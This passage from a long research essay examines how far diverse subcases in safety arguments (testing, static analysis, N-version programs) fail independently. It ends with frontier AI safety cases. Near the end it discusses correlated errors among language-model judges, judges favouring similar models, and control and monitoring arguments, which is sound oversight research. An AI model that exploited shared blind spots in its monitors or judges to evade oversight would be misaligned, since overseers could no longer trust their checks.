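Assessors can look for such links systematically by listing what the favourable result of each subcase depended on: the version of the program, the documents that defined a correct result, the tools and their settings, the input data, and the people. *Combining Software Evidence*, by Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, offers a useful starting list. It says that trust in an item of evidence depends on how well others reviewed it, the qualification of any tool, and the competence of the staff. Evidence about the wrong version of a program, or from a tool with a disabling limitation, deserves no trust.

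The assessors then ask where each item on the list came from, and ask the same about each answer. For example, the testers' list of code to exercise came from the coverage tool, which took it from a control flow graph derived from the source code. If the static analysis traces back to the same graph, both subcases depend on it.

The assessors should ask whether a mistake at a meeting point could make both subcases look favourable while the claim is false, because only those meeting points matter. Suppose that both teams use the developers' list of entry points, which are the places where operators or other systems can start a part of the program. If the list omits a genuine entry point, both teams will suspect code that is reachable. This will waste time but won't compromise safety. If the list wrongly includes an old debugging menu that the plant's software can no longer open, the testers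 will start the menu directly and count its code as exercised. The analyser will treat the same code as reachable, so both subcases will succeed although the claim is false.

For the running example, the result might look like this:

| What both subcases rely on | How it could mislead both | What would separate or check it |
|---|---|---|
| The build of the program | Both teams receive a build without the debugging modules | Compare both builds with the delivered program |
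| The compiler | It adds unreachable code that the source code doesn't show | Measure coverage on the executable program |
| The control flow graph | It omits a routine, so neither tool reports it | Have a different tool build a second graph from the executable program |
| The list of entry points | It includes a menu that nobody can open in service | Have someone outside both teams derive the list from the operating procedures |

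Comparing the builds takes minutes and removes a doubt that more testing or analysis would not. Other checks take more work, and the engineers may choose instead to leave the shared item in place and state how much doubt it adds. If the checks reduce the total shared doubt to 0.2 percentage points, and the subcases are otherwise independent, the formula for a shared assumption gives a joint doubt of about 0.7%. That would satisfy a regulator who required 99% confidence, whereas the same subcases fell well short with 2 points of shared doubt.

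The search can reveal only links that somebody recognises. Two analysts who learned the same method from the same textbook may share a blind spot that appears on neither list. Finding no links is therefore weaker evidence of independence than finding several and removing them.

### What regulators and standards require

The independence that matters for the Sizewell B plant is between its two protection systems, which use different technology. Littlewood and Rushby reported in 2012 that British nuclear assessors had a recommended limit of one in 100,000 on claims about common causes of failure. The primary system was required to achieve one in 1,000, so a calculation within that limit could credit the second system with at most about a hundredfold improvement. The argument about the primary system's software was separate. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that the engineers used two subcases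 for it, under a "special case" procedure in the regulator's assessment principles.

The regulator's more recent two-part rule, which Parkes described in 2022, requires the confidence-building measures to be independent of production in both people and techniques. The rule alone doesn't require separate specifications, and an independent team that judges the product against the producers' own requirements will inherit any mistake in them. Requiring both parts also doesn't justify multiplying the doubts about them together, and the assessor still has to judge how much the second part adds.

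UK Defence Standard 00-55 pairs proof with statistical testing. These two subcases are conceptually independent in Weaver's sense, but they can still share a specification. Bloomfield and Littlewood do not quantify what the proof adds to the tests, and they doubt that real subcases are independent enough to justify multiplying the doubts about each. According to Weaver and colleagues, by 2004 another British defence standard, 00-56, called for a safety case with evidence tailored to the particular system.

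Civil aviation rules require that no single equipment failure can cause a catastrophe. Engineers use common-cause analysis to look for events that would defeat several safeguards together, and zonal analysis to examine what sits close together in the aircraft. The target for critical functions is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby explain this target using a fleet of 100 aircraft, which might fly ten million hours in its lifetime. If there are 100 possible catastrophic failures, each must be rare enough that the fleet can expect to avoid them all. Certification experts from the Americas and Europe doubted that any single complex channel of software could be trusted to that degree, and recommended diverse or simpler designs as a safeguard.

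Railway signalling has a similar rule. Under the European standard EN 50129, two or more items may share a safety function if they are independent of one another and must agree before a train can proceed. In both industries, engineers can use the independence of equipment to calculate a failure rate. A failure rate is different from an assessor's confidence, and showing that two computers fail independently doesn't show that the tests and the proof of their software also fail independently.

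Weaver and colleagues propose a simpler rule for evidence. Every safety-critical goal would need at least two items of evidence that are at least conceptually independent. A less critical goal would need only one, since several such goals must fail before a hazard arises. They offer this rule as a replacement for safety integrity levels, which prescribe more demanding development techniques for more critical software. An early version of their ideas underlies SW01, the British standard for air traffic software that pairs a main subcase with a simple one. Their rule doesn't quantify how much the items must differ.

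## Judging diverse support without numbers

Some safety engineers think nobody should calculate confidence in a safety argument, at least until someone has shown that such calculations are trustworthy. On this view, an assessor with two diverse subcases should write down what could make each one wrong, check whether the same thing could make both wrong, and then decide whether to accept the safety claim.

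*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) makes the most thorough case for caution. Graydon and Holloway collected 12 methods from 15 papers. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or one of its relatives, and one takes weighted averages. Most of the papers apply their method to an example and get a plausible result, which isn't enough to show that the method is reliable. Graydon and Holloway therefore reproduced the published examples where they could and altered them, keeping the original weights and rules, to look for implausible results that would be a reason to doubt the method.

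Nine of the 12 methods gave implausible results. For two of the others, including the "noisy or" of Guiochet and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway had no worked example they could reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable for altering. They didn't test Littlewood and Wright's network, because it was never proposed as a general technique for assessors.

### One weak subclaim among many strong ones

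In a method by Ayoub and colleagues, the assessor scores how far each item of evidence is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain. The scores for a claim about all the hazards are the averages of the scores for each hazard. Graydon and Holloway applied the method to a system with 21 hazards. Formal verification covers 20 of them, with a sufficiency of 0.80 each, and other analysis and tests cover the remaining one. The claim about all 21 hazards gets a sufficiency of 0.801.

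Suppose somebody typed the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, so the proof doesn't show what the engineers intended. Sufficiency for that hazard drops to 0.05. But the other nineteen proofs are sound, so the overall figure drops only to 0.765, and the argument still counts as acceptable.

Multiplying causes the opposite problem. Graydon and Holloway applied a method by Cyra and Górski to a hypothetical system with 20 hazards. The assessor was certain that engineers had dealt with four of them, had very high confidence about 13, and had high confidence about three. The method gave "very low" confidence in the system's safety. It gave the same rating when the assessor was certain about 19 hazards but had almost no support for the claim that engineers had dealt with the other one, so an assessor could not use the rating to tell ordinary doubts from a serious gap.

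Another of their examples is a diversity argument. A proof gives 95% belief that a program is correct, but a failed test gives 95% disbelief. Duan and colleagues' method combines these into 49% belief and 49% disbelief. Adding a source code inspection that gives only 60% belief changes the result to 51% belief and 47% disbelief. But a wrong compiler setting could explain all three results, because neither the proof nor the inspection examined the compiled program. In that case, the inspection would be no reason to discount the failed test.

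### Counting the same evidence twice

Taking a simple average of confidence in the subclaims makes the result depend on how finely engineers divide the argument, a choice that alone shouldn't change anyone's confidence in the system. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two subclaims at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If the engineers split the stronger subclaim into ten smaller ones, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%.

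Graydon and Holloway found this problem in three methods. One of their examples is based on Yamamoto's method, which uses a scale from −2 to 2. In it, a system with ten hazards scores 1.85 even though the responsible engineer thinks one hazard is probably not under control. Merging the other nine hazards into one lowers the score to 1.25, although the system and the evidence haven't changed.

However, their most dramatic figure appears to be a mistake. In the example with 21 hazards, they merge 19 into one and report that sufficiency falls from 0.765 to 0.079, which would make the argument unacceptable. They seem to have divided the total for the three remaining hazards by 21 instead of three. With the correct divisor, sufficiency still falls sharply, to 0.555, but the argument remains acceptable by the test they apply.

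Splitting can do more damage in a diversity argument than in an average. An average can't exceed the confidence in the best subclaim, however many subclaims there are, but multiplying doubts has no such limit. Suppose a static analysis leaves a doubt of 10%, and two departments each write a summary of it. If the engineers treat the summaries as independent subcases, the calculated doubt falls to 1%, although the summaries add no evidence about the program. A third summary would reduce the doubt to 0.1%. The Fréchet bound avoids this problem because it gives 90% confidence however many summaries there are.

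A reviewer would probably notice if two pieces of evidence summarized the same report, but would be less likely to notice if a coverage report and a static analysis both relied on the same control flow graph. If they do, the safety case counts the graph twice. Graydon and Holloway note that Ayoub and colleagues, whose method assumes independent evidence, admitted that safety arguments often violate this assumption.

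Asking whether the people were independent isn't enough either. A method by Nair and colleagues includes a questionnaire about the log in which engineers record hazards. Its questions cover whether different people wrote and checked the log, whether records show who attended the workshops, and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway point out that two completely incompetent engineers could get top marks if they worked separately and their incompetence was documented.

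### Eliminating reasons for doubt

*Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, bases confidence on the doubts that engineers have eliminated. The engineers list every reason they can think of why the argument might be wrong, called defeaters, and show why each one doesn't apply. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt" and distinguishes doubts about a claim from doubts about its evidence. The Software Engineering Institute's slides *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) add doubts about inferences and apply the approach to formal proofs.

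For the running example, part of the list might look like this:

| Reason for doubt | Subcases affected | What the engineers did about it |
|---|---|---|
| The testers wrongly blamed a gap in coverage on a rare operating mode | Testing | Static analysis confirmed that the mode can reach the code |
| The analyser wrongly assumed that a computed jump can reach a routine | Static analysis | The tests ran the routine in normal operation |
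| The control flow graph omits a routine | Both | Nothing yet |

In the first two rows, each subcase removes a doubt about the other, which is the purpose of a diversity argument. The third row lists an assumption that both subcases share. The engineers can find out whether it holds only by checking the graph, however good the tests and the analysis are.

This works only if the engineers write down each doubt once and mark every subcase it affects. If the two teams keep separate lists, the testers may write "coverage tool misconfigured" and the analysts "indirect calls not found" without anyone realising that both entries concern the same graph.

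Eliminative argumentation also has its own measure, Baconian probability, which records how many of the identified doubts the engineers have eliminated. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) examines how to define it. The list of doubts is more useful than the count. Reading the count as a fraction brings back the splitting problem, because one doubt eliminated out of two becomes ten out of eleven if somebody splits the eliminated doubt into ten.

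BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, switched to this approach from a numerical one. It used Bayesian networks in the safety cases it prepared between 2010 and 2016, and these satisfied its auditors. For its 2018 certification it used eliminative induction instead. The company says that the new approach let it question the structure of the argument as well as the evidence, and appears to make the safety case more honest. This is the company's own opinion, and it doesn't show that the product was safer.

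### A separate argument about confidence

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues split the safety case into two arguments. The safety argument covers only hazards and how the engineers control them. A separate confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues consider this clearer than the usual practice of mixing the two, which they say leads to rambling documents whose weaknesses are easy to overlook.

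The confidence argument attaches to the safety argument at marked points. Each point concerns an inference from subclaims to a claim, an item of context such as a list of hazards, or the use of evidence to support a claim. At each one, the engineers have to show that there are grounds for believing that part of the argument, that they have identified the remaining gaps in their knowledge, and that these gaps are too small to cause concern.

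In the running example, the engineers would use one point to discuss whether the testers used the right version of the program and whether the test oracle was sound. At a second point, they would discuss the same kind of question for the static analysis. The shared control flow graph belongs at a third point, on the inference from the two subclaims to the claim that there is no unreachable code, because that inference is only as strong as the difference between the subcases. Bloomfield and Rushby's sideclaim has nearly the same role as this third point. If the engineers mention the graph only at the two evidence points, they may judge the gap tolerable each time, and nobody will have considered what happens when both subcases fail together.

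According to *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments*, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends submitting a separate confidence argument with an assurance case, a term that includes safety cases. Hawkins and colleagues say that, unless the evidence is purely statistical, one has to reason about the sources of uncertainty in words before quantifying anything. They don't rule out quantifying, but leave it to people who expect to benefit from it.

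Neither approach provides a rule for deciding when a remaining doubt is too small to matter. Two reviewers could agree that the control flow graph is unverified and still disagree about whether to accept the claim. Unaided judgement is also inconsistent. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to assess simple arguments on a verbal scale, and to assess some of them again. A student's two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 categories, depending on the type of argument. The method's results differed from the students' answers by about as much, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either the method or unaided judgement.

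### What the replies answer

Bloomfield and Rushby mainly reply that most of the implausible results come from putting numbers on arguments that assessors should already have rejected. Their method allows a calculation only after assessors have resolved every defeater and judged every subclaim true. Nobody would judge the subclaim with the worthless proof true, so the argument would go back to the engineers before anyone took an average. A failed test would also stop the process until somebody had explained it.

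This answers the examples with a weak subclaim or contrary evidence well, but it is less complete for a subclaim that is only somewhat weak. If 19 subclaims have 95% confidence and one has 70%, assessors might accept them all, and the average would be about 94%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to notice the 70% by looking at the separate figures. They also suggest multiplying confidences as an extra warning, since weak subclaims lower a product sharply.

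They answer the splitting problem by arguing that real arguments divide naturally into parts, and that dividing them differently would change the confidence in each part. If engineers cut a test campaign into ten parts, for example, each part would earn less confidence than the whole campaign. For an average over hazards, their own formula contains a simpler solution, because it weights each part by its share of the risk. If the ten new subclaims together keep the original subclaim's half share, confidence stays at 72.5%.

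The reply about test campaigns is correct for a diversity argument as long as nobody doubts the assumptions behind the tests. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example, 4,603 demands without a failure left a doubt of 1%. A tenth of those demands would leave a doubt of about 63%, and multiplying ten such doubts gives 1% again.

But if there is a 1% chance that the test demands don't represent real use, the bound on the doubt is 1.99% for 4,603 demands and about 1.01% for a single campaign of 9,206. If the engineers present the longer campaign as two independent subcases of 4,603 demands each, they get 1.99% × 1.99%, or 0.04%, which is about 25 times too low. Each half gives less confidence than the whole, as Bloomfield and Rushby say it should. But multiplying the doubts is wrong because the two halves share the doubt about representativeness. If the demands are unrepresentative, both halves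 are wrong together.

Bloomfield and Rushby would say that the sideclaim about independence is false here, and that assessors should reject the argument. That is right, but assessors can only do so if they notice the problem. A weak subclaim at least has a low figure attached to it. But if testing and static analysis share a blind spot that nobody has found, their figures are still 95% and 90%, and the formula still gives 99.5%. The assessors may even be more confident in the sideclaim because nobody looked hard for a connection.

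Graydon and Holloway's more general complaint also stands. They want evidence that typical assessors get trustworthy results. They suggest testing whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar figures, whether different but acceptable arguments about the same system give similar figures, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. The last test is hard to run because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the published counterexamples, but they don't report any such test of their own method. Qualitative methods need the same evidence, and QNX's experience doesn't provide it.

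### Whether the number helps the person who decides

Both sides agree that someone has to examine the argument in words first, but they disagree about what happens when a regulator receives a figure such as 99.5% and can't tell how carefully anyone checked the subcases for independence.

Graydon and Holloway think such a figure may be worse than none, because readers may trust a calculation more than a verbal judgement that is equally well founded, simply because it looks precise. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the Challenger disaster, while engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold.

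For a diversity argument, Graydon and Holloway's worry seems justified when the safety case reports a single figure. The regulator can't learn anything about the control flow graph from "99.5%", but can see exactly what to ask about from the open row in the table of doubts. But the table doesn't show how much the open row matters. If the regulator requires 99% confidence, the running example leaves room for only about 0.6 percentage points of shared doubt, and the regulator can ask whether the doubt about the graph is smaller than that. The regulator can do this without assuming that the subcases are independent.

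## Whether separately made work fails independently

How much a second subcase adds depends on how often separately made work is wrong together. Researchers have measured this for computer programs, physical constants and AI models. The oldest evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Its advocates hoped that teams working apart would make different mistakes, as engineers do when they make a diversity argument.

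### Why hard inputs make programs fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that writing programs separately isn't enough to make them fail independently. Of all the programmers who might have written the program, let θ(*x*) be the share whose programs would fail on input *x*. A program picked at random then fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ(*x*) over the inputs that arise in use.

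Now pick two programs separately. On any one input, whether one fails has no bearing on whether the other does, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs gives E[θ²], whereas multiplying the two failure rates gives (E[θ])². The difference between these is by definition the variance of θ, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent.

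Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins whose chance of landing tails depends on the conditions of the toss. Similarly, suppose two inputs are equally common, and 40% of programs fail on one and 60% on the other. A program picked at random fails half the time, so if failures were independent, two such programs would fail together 25% of the time. They actually fail together 26% of the time, the average of 16% (0.4 × 0.4) and 36% (0.6 × 0.6).

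That gap is small because the two inputs are almost equally hard. Suppose instead that 99% of inputs never make any program fail, but that each of the remaining 1% makes 10% of programs fail. A program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. They actually do so on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often. When one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other has a 10% chance of failing too.

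Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they tried distributions they thought plausible. In one, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and on the rest between 1% and 10% of programs fail. A majority vote among five programs is then about 100 times less likely to fail than a single program. If the programs failed independently, it would be more than 100,000 times less likely to fail. Bringing the chance of failure below one in a billion would take seventeen programs, rather than the five needed under independence. Adding programs can even do harm if most programmers get the same inputs wrong, because the majority will then be wrong on those inputs.

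All this describes an average over programs that might have been written. A particular pair may happen to fail on entirely different inputs.

### Different methods

The theory assumes that both programs come from the same population of programmers. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, explains how Littlewood and Miller refined it in 1989 by allowing the two teams to use different methods, which may find different inputs hard. If θ_A and θ_B are the shares of programs that fail under each method, then

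P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. In the example with two equally common inputs, suppose 40% of programs written by method A fail on one input and 60% on the other, while the figures are reversed for method B. Programs from either method still fail half the time on average, but two programs written by different methods fail together only 24% of the time, compared with 25% if they failed independently.

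Bishop reports that negative correlation occurs in real programs. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs to shut down a nuclear reactor. In a follow-up, researchers switched individual faults on and off in early versions of the programs and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Some pairs caused far fewer joint failures than independence predicts. In these pairs, one program's only errors were 1s that should have been 0s, and the other's were 0s that should have been 1s, so the two could never both be wrong on the same input.

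Other pairs failed together far more often than independence predicts, and some of these had no mistake in common. This happened because the programs set an output to 1 if any of several conditions held. An error in calculating one condition shows only when all the others are false, and because both programs receive the same inputs, this happens in both at once. If it happens on 1% of inputs, two unrelated errors will cause joint failures about 100 times as often as the programs' individual failure rates would predict under independence. Two subcases could therefore fail together without sharing a mistake if both are tested only in the same rare circumstances.

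### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), tested independence directly. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Each had its own set, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

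The programs were good, with an average failure rate of 0.07% and six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight failed at once. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independence would have predicted about 127 inputs with multiple failures. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

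By Knight and Leveson's counts, when one program failed, the chance that another picked at random from the remaining 26 failed on the same input was about 1.8%, which is 36 times what independence predicts. One program failed on 323 inputs, and the same program from the other university failed on every one of them, though independent failures would hardly ever have coincided. Still, a second program chosen at random gave the right answer on about 98% of the inputs on which the first failed.

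Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. When asked which parts had been hardest, the students gave remarkably similar answers, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's theory.

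### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had not tested the method properly. They objected that students had written the programs by a casual process, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow diversity. They also said their own experiments had produced different results.

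In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that the programs in their experiment failed less often than any for which the critics had published failure rates. The students had tested their programs before submitting them, and the 200 tests were only a screen. The critics' most comparable study used a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left its six teams less room for diversity. That study also counted identical faults and didn't test whether the programs failed independently. Counting identical faults can miss shared failures because, as Knight and Leveson found, quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

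Another objection was that a vote produces a wrong answer only if the majority make the same error. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That holds for an aircraft in flight, but less so for a reactor, which can shut down safely when its channels disagree.

The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA study with 20 programs. According to their reply, a group that included John Kelly, one of their critics, collected the same kind of data from these programs and reached the same conclusion. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the interceptor problem, and it is still unclear how large the effect is elsewhere. Bishop suspects that this problem is close to a worst case, because its specification contains many conditions of the kind that hide errors until the same moment.

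### How much the extra programs still gained

A second or third program can still be useful even if the programs fail together more often than expected. The table shows how much less often a majority vote of three failed, on average, than a single program. The figure for Knight and Leveson follows from their published counts, and Bishop gives the figures for NASA and for a flight control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell.

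| Experiment | Programs | Reduction in failures from a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 19 times |
| NASA | 20 | 4 times |
| Iowa and Rockwell | 12 | 13 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 3 times |

If Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold. The NASA figure is less certain than the others. A table in Knight and Leveson's reply implies a reduction of about 30-fold, but Bishop describes the smaller figure as a statistically unbiased estimate. Results also varied widely around the averages. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of the NASA triples avoided every failure, while a tenth reduced failures by 20% or less.

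The largest and most recent set of programs comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write software from instructions. The study combined five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts at the original specification, and 48 passed the same kind of screening. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

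That ratio of 3.7 understates the dependence. If failures had been independent, a vote among three programs would have failed on average on about 0.3 inputs in a million. It failed on 131 in a million, compared with 387 for a single program. Many of the programs made the same mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, and a much smaller one would contain them. Changing the language or the agent did not prevent the mistake. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

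Ron and colleagues consider their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, and they stress that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible triples never failed. But 10,296 of those triples included at least two of the 27 programs, out of 48, that never failed on their own, so the majority was always correct. Of the other 7,000 triples, only about 22% never failed. Without one very poor program, the average for single programs would be about 173 failures instead of 387, much closer to the 131 for a vote of three. The vote does protect a user who can't tell in advance which program is the poor one.

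Bishop's review suggests that testing and debugging may leave behind the faults that programs share. In an experiment at KFK, a German nuclear research centre, flaws in the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Better management of the specification can help. In the Iowa and Rockwell experiment, a coordinator sent every correction to all the teams and checked that they had acted on it, and no faults from the specification remained after acceptance testing.

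Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low, as they are for the most critical systems. They also argue that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 demands and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in ten billion demands, and nobody can run enough tests to check that.

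### Physicists and the constants of nature

A program either works or fails on a given input, but an assessor states a degree of confidence, much as physicists do when they publish an estimate of a constant with a margin of error. Henrion and Fischhoff studied such estimates for constants including the speed of light and the charge on the electron. By Bloomfield and Littlewood's account of the study, physicists remained overconfident about their accuracy for more than a century, even though many groups worldwide were working on the same questions. Bloomfield and Littlewood find this chastening because few engineers would claim to understand their systems as well as physicists understand physics.

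Separate teams can all be overconfident if they overlook an error they share. Suppose that ten laboratories each make a random error of about 1 unit, and that a flaw in their standard method adds a further error of about 1 unit to every result. If the results were independent, their average would be accurate to about 0.3 units. The real figure is just over 1 unit, because averaging reduces only the random part, and adding laboratories would not bring it below about 1 unit. This may not be what happened with the physical constants, but the shared error plays the same role as a shared assumption in a safety case.

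### Language models as separate judges

Language models make it possible to study separate judges on a far larger scale. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. Across all pairs of models on the first leaderboard, when both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 60% and 33%.

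Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. They found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairings.

These figures show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but the joint doubt depends on how often both are wrong. Picking at random is also a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tempting answers would mislead separate human judges too, much as hard inputs mislead separate programmers.

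Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. They would agree about 81% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is about 0.46, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also accounts for how much probability each model gives to each answer.

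Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. The higher marks were partly deserved, since the better models also tended to resemble the judges. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge marked 71% of answers correct for a smaller model from its own family and 67% for a rival model, although on the multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller model scored 41% and the rival 51%. Like Kim and colleagues, they report that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

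Several papers from 2026 express the problem as an effective number of judges. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, then

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if they were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or instruction style did not remove the shared errors.

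Choosing more varied judges helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation was 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel still did better than any single member. By contrast, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%.

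Unlike a majority vote, a rule that every subcase must support the claim accepts a false claim only if all the subcases are wrong together. In the Colombian test, all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of questions, while the best model alone was wrong on 9.5%. So although the models did poorly when they voted, they would have been fairly good at objecting to wrong answers. They would also have objected to some right ones.

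### From programs and judges to arguments

Programs, physicists and language models all failed together more often than independence predicts, so an assessor shouldn't assume that two subcases are independent just because different people produced them. The size of the effect is much harder to estimate. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, joint failures of two programs were about 36 times as common as independence predicts. Applying that factor to the running example would raise the joint doubt from 0.5% to 18%, which is impossible because the joint doubt can't exceed the 5% that testing alone leaves.

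Such large factors are possible only because the programs rarely failed. For two programs with the average failure rate, the factor of 36 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.02. By the correlation formula given earlier, the same correlation between testing and static analysis would raise the joint doubt only to about 0.6%. A correlation of 0.39, like that among the nine judges, would raise it to about 3.1%. Neither figure is an estimate for testing and static analysis, and the gap between them shows that we can learn little from the experiments about a particular pair of subcases.

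Most of the experiments also compare people or models doing the same task in the same way, so they are most relevant where separate teams analyse the same evidence. They give good reason to expect shared mistakes there. Testing and static analysis work in different ways, so Littlewood and Miller's covariance, which could be positive or negative, is the better guide for combining them. Some faults in the reactor programs were negatively correlated, but this doesn't show that engineers can produce negative correlation on purpose.

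None of these studies checked safety arguments against what later happened. Littlewood and Wright say that independence has proved "extremely elusive" for programs and ask whether the same is true of arguments. To answer that question directly, researchers would need past safety cases in which assessors recorded their confidence in each subcase before combining them. They would also need to know which claims later turned out to be false and whether both subcases had supported each of them.

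The study would have to be large. If two subcases are wrong 5% and 10% of the time, both would be wrong in about 5 of 1,000 claims if their failures were independent, and in about 12 if the correlation were 0.1, so even 1,000 claims would only just distinguish the two possibilities. Many false claims would also never be discovered, because a protection system that is ten times worse than claimed may still operate for its whole life without an accident.

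An experiment with planted mistakes would be more practical. Researchers could prepare several hundred small programs, some with unreachable code and some without, and have one team test each program and another run static analysis on it. For some programs, they could also plant a mistake in a document or tool that both teams use. They could then count how often both teams accept a program that contains unreachable code. The researchers would know the right answer for every program, so they would not have to wait for accidents. However, small programs may not be difficult in the same ways as reactor software.

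## Diverse subcases in safety cases for advanced AI

Companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models, usually give several reasons for thinking a model is safe. The model may have failed tests of a dangerous ability, it may refuse harmful requests, its training may have given it acceptable aims, and a monitor may watch what it does. Some of these reasons support different claims, so they are not all diverse subcases for the same claim.

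*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses four categories of argument, starting with a system's total inability to cause a catastrophe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three: that the system can't cause the harm (inability), that it could but other measures prevent it (control), and that it could but won't (trustworthiness).

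UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI*, a page by the British government's AI safety institute, explained that tests of ability were enough for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because the models of the time lacked the abilities behind them. At least one developer can no longer argue this way about cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), published with the model GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access. Without the argument from inability, the other arguments in a safety case for cyberattacks have to supply all the confidence.

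### Which subcases support the same claim

Take the claim that deploying a model will not lead to a catastrophic cyberattack. The usual lines of support relate to it, and to each other, in different ways:

| Line of support | Attacks that it addresses | Relation to the other lines |
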